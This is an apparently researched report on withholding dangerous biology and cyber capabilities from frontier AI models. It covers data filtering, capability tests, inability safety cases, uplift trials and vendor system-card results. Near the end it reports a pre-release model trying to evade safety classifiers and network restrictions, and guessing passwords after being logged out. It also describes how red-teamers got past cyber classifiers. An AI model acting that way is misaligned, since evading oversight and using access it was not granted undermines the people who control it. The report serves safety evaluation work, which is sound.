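The dropped questions probably tested some knowledge too. The stronger filter lowered scores by 24 points on those questions and by only 9 on the ones the team kept. If the dropped questions had measured only test-taking skill, filtering should have had little effect on their scores. One of them is about what a viral enzyme does, and a model that knows some virology could pick the true description without seeing the question. Dropping these questions makes the test cleaner but also discards some real evidence.

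The fill-in version, in which the model doesn't see the choices, has 1,076 questions. The team left out 197 others that make no sense without the choices, such as those with the answer "Both A and C", and adjusted each answer's probability for length. When the team altered the models' internal activity to draw out correct answers, the filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but their fill-in scores did not. The team suspects that the alterations brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

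All of these figures are for biology, so a developer that relies on WMDP's cybersecurity questions should repeat the checks on those. The questions are also public, and Wallace and colleagues used the biology and chemistry ones as training material, so a high score may mean only that a model was trained on them.

Developers can use at least five kinds of test, and the later ones below generally rule out more. A model "passes" a test if the tester finds no sign of the capability.

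### Factual questions

A model passes a test of factual questions if it scores no better than guessing, which shows that it can't recall those facts when asked in that format. The developer should compare the score with the range that guessing would produce. On 868 four-choice questions, a model that guesses will score between about 22% and 28% about 95% of the time. The filtered models scored 34% to 35%, above that range, so they did not quite pass in the multiple-choice format, although the strictest filters brought fill-in scores close to chance.

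A model that passes might still be useful to someone who supplies the facts, and failing doesn't show that a model is dangerous. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

### Questions with documents supplied

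Here the tester gives the model a relevant paper and checks whether the model can use it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered almost as well as the unfiltered model once they had the right abstract, so they failed the test. A pass would show that the model can't use the information even when it is given it, which is more than filtering is meant to achieve. It would not show what the model could do with a different document or after fine-tuning.

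The documents given to participants also affect how much a model seems to help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices the published paper behind a difficult virology task. They acknowledge that this tested how well people could interpret the paper, with or without a model, and probably reduced the model's measured benefit. A developer that wants to know whether a model can do the research itself should make the model search for the paper.

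### Long tasks with tools

An attacker would need a model to do more than answer questions. In tests published in September 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two such tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to suggesting that the model lacks the capability, but the evidence is weak. The model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and also get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. It met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts the test because the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept ones that wouldn't, and it plans to stop using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on both fragment design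 and screening evasion.

A finding that a model lacks a capability also holds only for the time, computing and materials that the tester allowed. Anthropic tested its models on the harmless task of designing RNA sequences, normally giving them two hours of tool use and one million tokens. When it gave them 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports on earlier attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure.

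### Trials with people

Two trials published in February 2026 compared people who had models with people who had only the internet, and came to very different answers.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The novices with access also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so a trial can understate the danger if its participants are not yet good at using AI.

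*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus commonly used in gene therapy. About half of them could use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

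That looks like a pass, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If ten people with models had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would still not have been statistically significant. Other results favoured the models:

- In the cell culture task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner.
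- People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models were least reliable in molecular cloning, where they often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

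The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory in eight weeks. It provides little evidence about experts or the much stronger models available now. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the trial, adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

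Neither trial compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one, as a developer would need to do to show that withholding the capability had worked. By a standard calculation, that comparison would need more than 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%.

### Fine-tuning by the tester

A tester can also try to train the ability back in, as a determined attacker would. This test matters most for models with open weights. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, a good training system and at least $1 million of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to stop gpt-oss from refusing requests, make it better at using a web browser and give it practice at biology. Because the model was weak at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained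 gpt-oss to spot them.

The resulting model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It did about as well as o3 on separate tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

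Passing this test shows that a particular amount of training, by a particular method, did not produce the ability. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the method. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on worked demonstrations, as the best way to check for hidden abilities. Failure to produce an ability with reinforcement learning is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that leads to success but doesn't directly encourage a model to explore intelligently. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning after finding that supervised fine-tuning did little to improve cybersecurity ability.

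Reinforcement learning is an especially weak test of a model whose training data was filtered. If the model never learned a subject, it may never succeed at a task in it, leaving reinforcement learning with nothing to strengthen. Training on the missing papers could still restore the knowledge, so the tester should try both methods and report how much data and computing recovery took. The tester should then repeat the easier tests on the fine-tuned model with documents and tools available, because a defence that survives each attack separately may fail when someone combines them.

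The tester also needs a model to compare with. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data. But o4-mini, which had no such reduction, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology after both were similarly trained not to refuse. Without that comparison, OpenAI could have attributed any weakness it found in gpt-oss to the reduction.

### The inability safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in the nuclear and aviation industries already write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an "inability" safety case, in which the developer argues that a model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer divides this claim into specific red lines and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them. *Safety case template for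 frontier AI* (2024) applies this kind of argument to the risk of cyberattacks. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were then relying mainly on inability to argue that their models could not cause a catastrophe.

*Safety Cases* requires the developer to support five claims. These involve a red team (a group that looks for ways to cause harm with the model) and proxy tasks (safer stand-ins for harmful tasks).

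1. A model that can't do the proxy tasks can't carry out the harmful plans that the red team identified.
2. The model can't do the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning aimed at them.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the model has it.
4. The model will remain unable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
5. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as real attackers and the model itself.

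The developer should also demonstrate a margin of safety, ideally by showing that the model fails at easier versions of the dangerous task. This is difficult when the developer has withheld only one narrow subject. For example, a model that is good at the rest of biology will do well on many of the easier versions, even if it lacks the facts that matter most. In that case, a better margin might be how much more it would cost to recover the capability than a plausible attacker could spend.

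The fourth claim is the hardest to support for open weights. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", with the model's refusal of harmful requests as evidence. That evidence doesn't support the claim, because refusal is a tendency that fine-tuning can remove. *Safety Cases* is more careful. It groups unlearning with control measures, which require secure weights, and expects the developer to keep checking that the model has not regained the knowledge.

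Inability arguments also become harder to make as models improve. *Safety Cases* rates them weak in this respect, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case that relies partly on a model lacking either basic awareness of its situation or the stealth of the most capable humans. Its authors expect to drop that part from any future version. An argument that a model lacks a few experimental facts in biology could hold for longer, since a model can't easily deduce them.

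In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic no longer relies entirely on the argument that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. For known biological and chemical weapons, the company could not confidently rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, so it relies on safeguards. For novel weapons, it still argues that the model lacks the capability, citing the model's weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and unreliable protocols. These are general weaknesses that the next model may not have.

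Much of the evidence for that conclusion comes from small panels of experts. On a panel of three chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero out of four. With panels this small, one reviewer's opinion can change the result.

### When to repeat the tests

A pass describes one version of a model with one set of tools. A developer that depends on an inability argument should test again whenever either changes, and also when the model's related skills improve. A reasonable schedule would be:

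| Occasion | Tests to run |
| --- | --- |
| End of pretraining | Factual questions in both formats, compared with an unfiltered model where possible |
| After post-training, and after any later specialised training | Factual questions, supplied documents and long tasks, on a version that doesn't refuse |
| Before adding a tool, such as web search or laboratory software | Supplied documents and long tasks, using that tool |
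| When related abilities improve, such as coding, image analysis or experimental planning | Long tasks and fine-tuning |
| Before publishing the weights | All of the above, with the most thorough fine-tuning the developer can afford |
| About every six months | A trial with people, using the strongest current model |

Later training can change a model's abilities in the subject of concern. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model made by further training GPT-5.5 for biology and drug discovery. If a test had found that GPT-5.5 lacked a biology capability, that result would not show that the new model lacked it too.

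GovAI proposed the six-month interval because long trials don't fit companies' model release schedules. It says the main obstacle to running them is a lack of skilled staff more than a lack of money. Anthropic sometimes skips trials with people for models that don't advance the state of the art. This saves effort for ordinary models but is a poor rule for models trained on filtered data, because a filtering mistake could make a model better at the dangerous subject without raising its general scores.

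A developer can't withdraw published weights if a later test finds the capability, so its tests before release need a margin large enough to allow for future improvements in tools and training methods.

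## What happened when developers withheld capabilities from frontier models

Almost all experiments on withholding capabilities used models far smaller than frontier models, the most capable of their time. The main evidence about frontier models is what happened when companies tried withholding capabilities from products they released. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has looked into filtering weapons data, tried to reduce one model's skill at cyberattacks, and left cyber tasks out of another model's training. Anthropic publishes many test results but few details of how it trains its models, so it is often hard to tell what caused a result.

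### Weapons knowledge in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. The description of the training data in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) says the company used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. These methods are routine, and the description does not connect them with weapons.

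A participant in a later online discussion wrote that Anthropic had filtered some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the training data for Opus 4. According to this person, Anthropic did so to keep the model below the threshold at which company policy required the stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which focus on biology.

If so, filtering did not give Anthropic the assurance it wanted. Opus 4 showed substantially greater ability in weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus, and several outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. When it repeated a set of harmful biology prompts with those safeguards switched on, they blocked every harmful response. The prompts were simple, so the result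 is weak evidence about how the safeguards would perform against a skilled attacker, but it did let Anthropic observe their effect. Anthropic could not observe the effect of filtering in a comparable way unless it had also trained an unfiltered Opus 4.

### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against filtering training data as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei agreed that filtering is attractive, because if a model knows nothing about a dangerous subject, nobody can extract that knowledge by bypassing its refusals or stealing its weights.

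But when Anthropic filtered out only very specific information, such as text directly about these weapons, the model's abilities changed relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the results, but that success would probably have required removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry material. That would have made the model much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not convinced that the reduction in risk was worth it.

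Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more research with tools instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had also tried filtering such data, but this didn't give it enough assurance. It preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen conversations, because it can adapt them to other threats and update them when someone finds a way around them.

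Wei limited the conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. The balance could differ for subjects with few legitimate uses, or for research papers on how developers keep control of AI systems, which a misaligned model might exploit.

This account can be reconciled with the Anthropic experiment by Chen and colleagues, which reported a useful reduction in weapons knowledge with no significant loss elsewhere, because the two addressed different questions. The experiment measured a drop of 2.9 points on a multiple-choice test, whereas Wei was asking whether a much stronger model could still help someone make a weapon. A model can lose a few facts and still give that help. The participant who described the filtering of Opus 4 made the related point that the ASL-3 threshold is low compared with what leading models can do. Bringing such a model below the threshold, even when the model has tools,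 means removing a great deal.

### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but thought people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. O'Brien asked for details that Wei had left out:

- how much dangerous ability the filters removed, and how much neighbouring knowledge went with it, compared with an unfiltered model
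- whether Anthropic had used a simple list of blocked terms or a filter with several stages
- whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects, or trained the model further on safe material to repair the damage
- whether the tests were exam questions or long practical tasks designed by experts
- whether Anthropic had run these experiments at all, or had extrapolated from simpler ones

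The choice of replacement text matters because O'Brien's team had found that replacing the removed text with more general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. A company that skipped this step could blame filtering for harming a model's knowledge of science when the harm came from a badly chosen replacement.

Other participants were harsher. One noticed that Wei's main claims about cost and tools were predictions ("likely would have required") and suspected that Anthropic had simply moved on to cheaper methods. Another estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. Anthropic could afford many such experiments, so money should not have been the obstacle. But a model of that size would be too weak to show whether filtering keeps a frontier model below a threshold, which is what Anthropic needed to know.

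O'Brien also proposed a way to avoid much of the cost to science. The developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and split it into two after midtraining:

1. The general model goes straight to ordinary post-training. More than 99% of users get this version. It might know biology up to about the first year of a doctorate.
2. The second model first trains on everything the filter removed, along with any other sensitive material the developer has, and then goes through post-training as well. Only people who have registered in advance, such as biologists, can use it.

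The developer does most of the pretraining only once. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, so teaching the second model the missing material might take about 8% as much computing as pretraining did. The second round of post-training would probably take more. Olmo 3's reported training times were 47 days for the earlier stages and nine for post-training. At that rate, the second version would add about 13 days to the original 56, or nearly a quarter. The share would be higher at a company that uses more of its computing for post-training. Removable modules are meant to achieve the same result with one training run.

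This proposal is a good answer to the objection about science if nearly all the people who need the withheld knowledge can register. It doesn't answer the objection about tools. O'Brien acknowledges in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering can't stop a model from using harmful knowledge supplied in its prompt.

One participant extended the point about tools into a general argument against filtering. Even a perfectly filtered model could find the information by searching, so the developer would have to train it not to or monitor it. If either method worked reliably, the developer could use it on an unfiltered model and wouldn't need the filter. The argument depends on that reliability. If monitoring fails one time in a hundred, an attacker who gets through to a filtered model still has to make it find and combine the right papers, while an unfiltered model may simply answer. The argument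 also doesn't apply to open-weight models, which, as O'Brien pointed out, have no such safeguards.

Anthropic followed Wei's reasoning with its later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as able to help significantly with known chemical and biological weapons. The company had assumed the same of Sonnet 4.6, an earlier mid-range model. Anthropic responds with real-time classifiers, exemptions for approved users, payments to people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the weights.

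### Claude Opus 4.7

Cybersecurity gave Anthropic a reason to try withholding capabilities again. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than its predecessors at writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a software flaw to make the software do what an attacker wants. When Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

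Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Later the same month it released Opus 4.7 to everyone, after experimenting with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities during training. According to an article reposted by TechYes, the company had promised to test its new cyber safeguards on less capable models first, and Opus 4.7 was the first of these.

Opus 4.7 was indeed weaker. gentic.news gives these success rates on expert-level hacking tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models:

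| Model | Expert tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |

Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.7 on every relevant evaluation, not just those on hacking. Opus 4.7 would therefore be expected to score lower here even without a deliberate reduction, so the 20-point gap between the two Claude models doesn't show that the attempt worked. Opus 4.7 scored less than 4 points below GPT-5.4, a competing general model, which suggests that any deliberate reduction was modest. Knowing more would require Anthropic's results for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction.

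### Cyber ability without cyber training

Anthropic said it took a different approach with its next models and avoided teaching them the task. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the company did not optimise the model for cyber ability, and Anthropic thinks any cyber skill it has probably comes from its general ability. Sonnet 5 was weaker at cyber tasks than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

In a firmer statement about Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. That makes Opus 5 the clearest example of a frontier model whose developer withheld practice at a dangerous skill while teaching related skills, including a lot of programming.

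The company ran the same tests on several models with their safeguards off. In ExploitBench, the model gets 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores a point for each of 16 stages, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find its own flaw in an up-to-date open-source program and start building an exploit. In the Firefox test, the model gets crashes that an earlier model found and has to write an exploit. CyScenarioBench simulates longer operations against a network, with monitoring and simulated employees.

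| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, average stages out of 16 | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, attempts with at least partial success | | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, complete exploits | | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
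| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 3.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

(The ExploitBench averages come from runs in which the test program told a model to keep trying if it stopped early.)

Anthropic interprets the results as showing that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. The Firefox test provides good support for the claim about exploitation. Opus 5 produced 131 complete exploits in 250 attempts and Mythos 5 produced 221, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The OSS-Fuzz counts of 4 and 13 are too small to add much evidence.

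The evidence for the first half is weaker. The OSS-Fuzz scores of 79.4% and 80% are so close that the remaining fifth of the targets may have been too hard for both models. The Firefox test gives the model known crashes to start from, so it doesn't measure bug-finding in the usual sense. Partial success on that test means gaining some control over the processor's registers, an early step in exploitation.

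One would still expect a model that had practised programming but not attacks to be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Finding a flaw means working out how a program will handle input its author did not expect, which programmers do whenever they debug or review code. Writing an exploit means arranging the program's memory in a particular way and defeating the protections meant to prevent that. Ordinary programmers almost never do this, so a model would get little practice at it from programming tasks.

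Opus 5 was much better at attacks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Between the two models' system cards, dated eight weeks apart, complete Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, and complete ExploitBench exploits from 2 to 99. Leaving out cyber tasks may have kept Opus 5 below the level of Mythos 5, but it did not prevent this improvement.

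Tests by AISI make the gap look smaller still. The institute gave an early version of Opus 5 three simulated networks to attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt:

- On an enterprise network called "The Last Ones", Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.
- On a similar network with some basic defences, it got to step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model.
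- On a simulated industrial control system, it did not finish. Mythos Preview is the only model that has.

AISI concluded that Opus 5, once it has a foothold inside, can attack small company networks with weak security about as well as the Mythos models can. These attacks depend more on chaining known weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, than on writing new exploits. Persistence, planning and a good knowledge of how computers work are probably enough for a model to chain these weaknesses. The simulated networks had no human defenders, so the result may not apply to a well-run company.

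AISI had already concluded from GPT-5.5 that cyberattack ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of gains in autonomy and programming, without explicit training, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Opus 5 fits that view well. If AISI is right, a developer can't withhold the capability just by leaving out the tasks that teach it, unless it also accepts a model that is worse at programming.

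### Why the evidence from Opus 5 is weak

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents the gap in exploitation ability between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as deliberate, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, also attributes it partly to avoiding relevant training. They may be right, but nobody can check, because there is no otherwise identical version of Opus 5 that was trained on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 is a different and generally stronger model, so it might be better at exploitation for the same reasons it is better at other tasks.

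Some of Anthropic's other results count against that explanation. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on three of six automated tests of AI research ability, and Anthropic considers the two comparable in that field. Yet Opus 5 produced only 59% as many Firefox exploits, so it does seem to lack something specific to exploitation. That could be practice, some other difference in the training data, or a difference in size that matters more for exploits than for research tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a summary of the release, doesn't settle the question because it lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

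"Did not deliberately train" also leaves other ways for Opus 5 to have learned cyber skills. The phrase refers to training tasks, and the model may well have read about exploits in pretraining. Its training data included text generated by other models, and if a model with strong cyber skills wrote some of the code, Opus 5 could have picked up a little of that skill. Ordinary programming tasks can also include security work, such as repairing a memory error, without anyone calling it cyber training. So Opus 5 shows only that a mild form of withholding was not enough, and we can't infer from it what a model would be like if its developer had removed everything that teaches attacks.

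Anthropic could get much better evidence with fairly little compute, because it would not have to repeat pretraining. It could add cyber tasks to the usual post-training for a copy of a pretrained model, then compare the result with the released version on both cyberattacks and ordinary programming.

### Claude Opus 5.5

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Mythos 5.1 had become the strongest model. It substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests that Anthropic reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the new model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document.

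Opus 5.5 caught up quickly. If it did so without specific training on cyber tasks, that would be the strongest evidence so far that general progress brings cyber ability with it, but this is unconfirmed. The summary of the Opus 5 card states that Anthropic did not specifically train that model for cyber tasks. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card contains no such statement, so Anthropic may have kept the policy without repeating it, or may have dropped it.

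The abilities are also moving into cheaper models. In late September Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, which beat the company's flagship on one agentic coding test. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first Sonnet with the cyber safeguards Anthropic had reserved for its best models. Its predecessor, Sonnet 5, had solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges and produced no complete exploits in ExploitBench.

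### What other developers have withheld

GovAI's August 2026 survey lists filtering among current safeguards, but there is little evidence of what it achieved in released models. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in the model's pretraining data, yet Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well on biology as o4-mini. The two models differ in other ways, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Halving a dataset is also a weak form of filtering. Papers repeat one another, so half of the papers on a subject will still contain most of the important facts.

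Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more ambitious case, because its Chinese developer, Moonshot, said it had reduced the model's hacking skills before publishing the weights. Opus 5 gives reason for caution about how much this can achieve, since Moonshot also wanted its model to be good at programming. Anyone who downloads the model can also give it the hacking practice it missed. To show that the reduction worked, Moonshot would have to compare the model with a version that kept those skills, testing both on complete exploits and on attacks against whole networks, because a model can be weak at the first and strong at the second.

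### Training the ability and restricting access

Anthropic let its strongest models develop high-risk abilities and chose to control who can use them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic reports that when Fable's classifiers activate, it scores about the same as the older Opus 4.8. An ordinary user who makes a dangerous request therefore gets results similar to those of a model without the newest abilities, even though Fable's weights contain them.

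OpenAI similarly offers three levels of access to GPT-5.5, which differ in what the model refuses. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports that the ordinary version scored 81.8% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, and the version for security professionals scored 81.9%. The two versions seem to have almost the same underlying ability, though the test would not show a difference in how well they write exploits. Anthropic has stopped using CyberGym because the best models score close to the maximum.

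Anthropic's cyber safeguards work in two steps. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. When the probe flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained this language model on harmful cyber conversations, then added attacks generated by its own automated attackers.

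The main advantage of safeguards over withholding a capability is that the developer can change what is blocked after release. Fable 5's safeguards blocked searches for flaws in all software. For Opus 5, Anthropic began to allow these searches in source code so that customers could fix their own products. It continued to block them in compiled programs, because attackers usually have only the compiled version when they lack the source code. Security professionals can apply for exemptions that allow more, and companies can apply to use the model for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. A developer that had withheld the skill of finding flaws would have had to retrain the model to make any of these changes.

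The safeguards held up fairly well in testing. One outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours attacking those on Opus 5 and completed one of the harmful tasks, using a prompt written for that task alone. A second company spent 16 hours without success, and a third made 150 automated attempts at each task and completed none. These efforts were short compared with what a government or a criminal group could sustain, and Anthropic does not expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust.

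The classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it tries to reduce the number of harmless requests they stop. The classifiers are needed because, without its additional safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often.

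Restricted access also makes the public more dependent on what the developer says about its own model, because outsiders can't test abilities they can't reach. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that AISI did not get to examine Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time that had happened with an Anthropic model. Outside testing can change the assessment of a model. AISI's tests had shown a smaller gap between Opus 5 and the Mythos models than Anthropic's own tests did.

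Controls on users don't restrict the developer's own copy, and the model may use an ability that nobody asked it to use. While Anthropic's staff were trying out Opus 5, monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it checked. An unfinished version that had been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic believes the model was only trying to complete its tasks. With Mythos 5.1, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A model that could not carry out an attack would be safer in such cases, regardless of how its developer managed access, but no company has yet shown that it can build such a model that is also excellent at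 programming.
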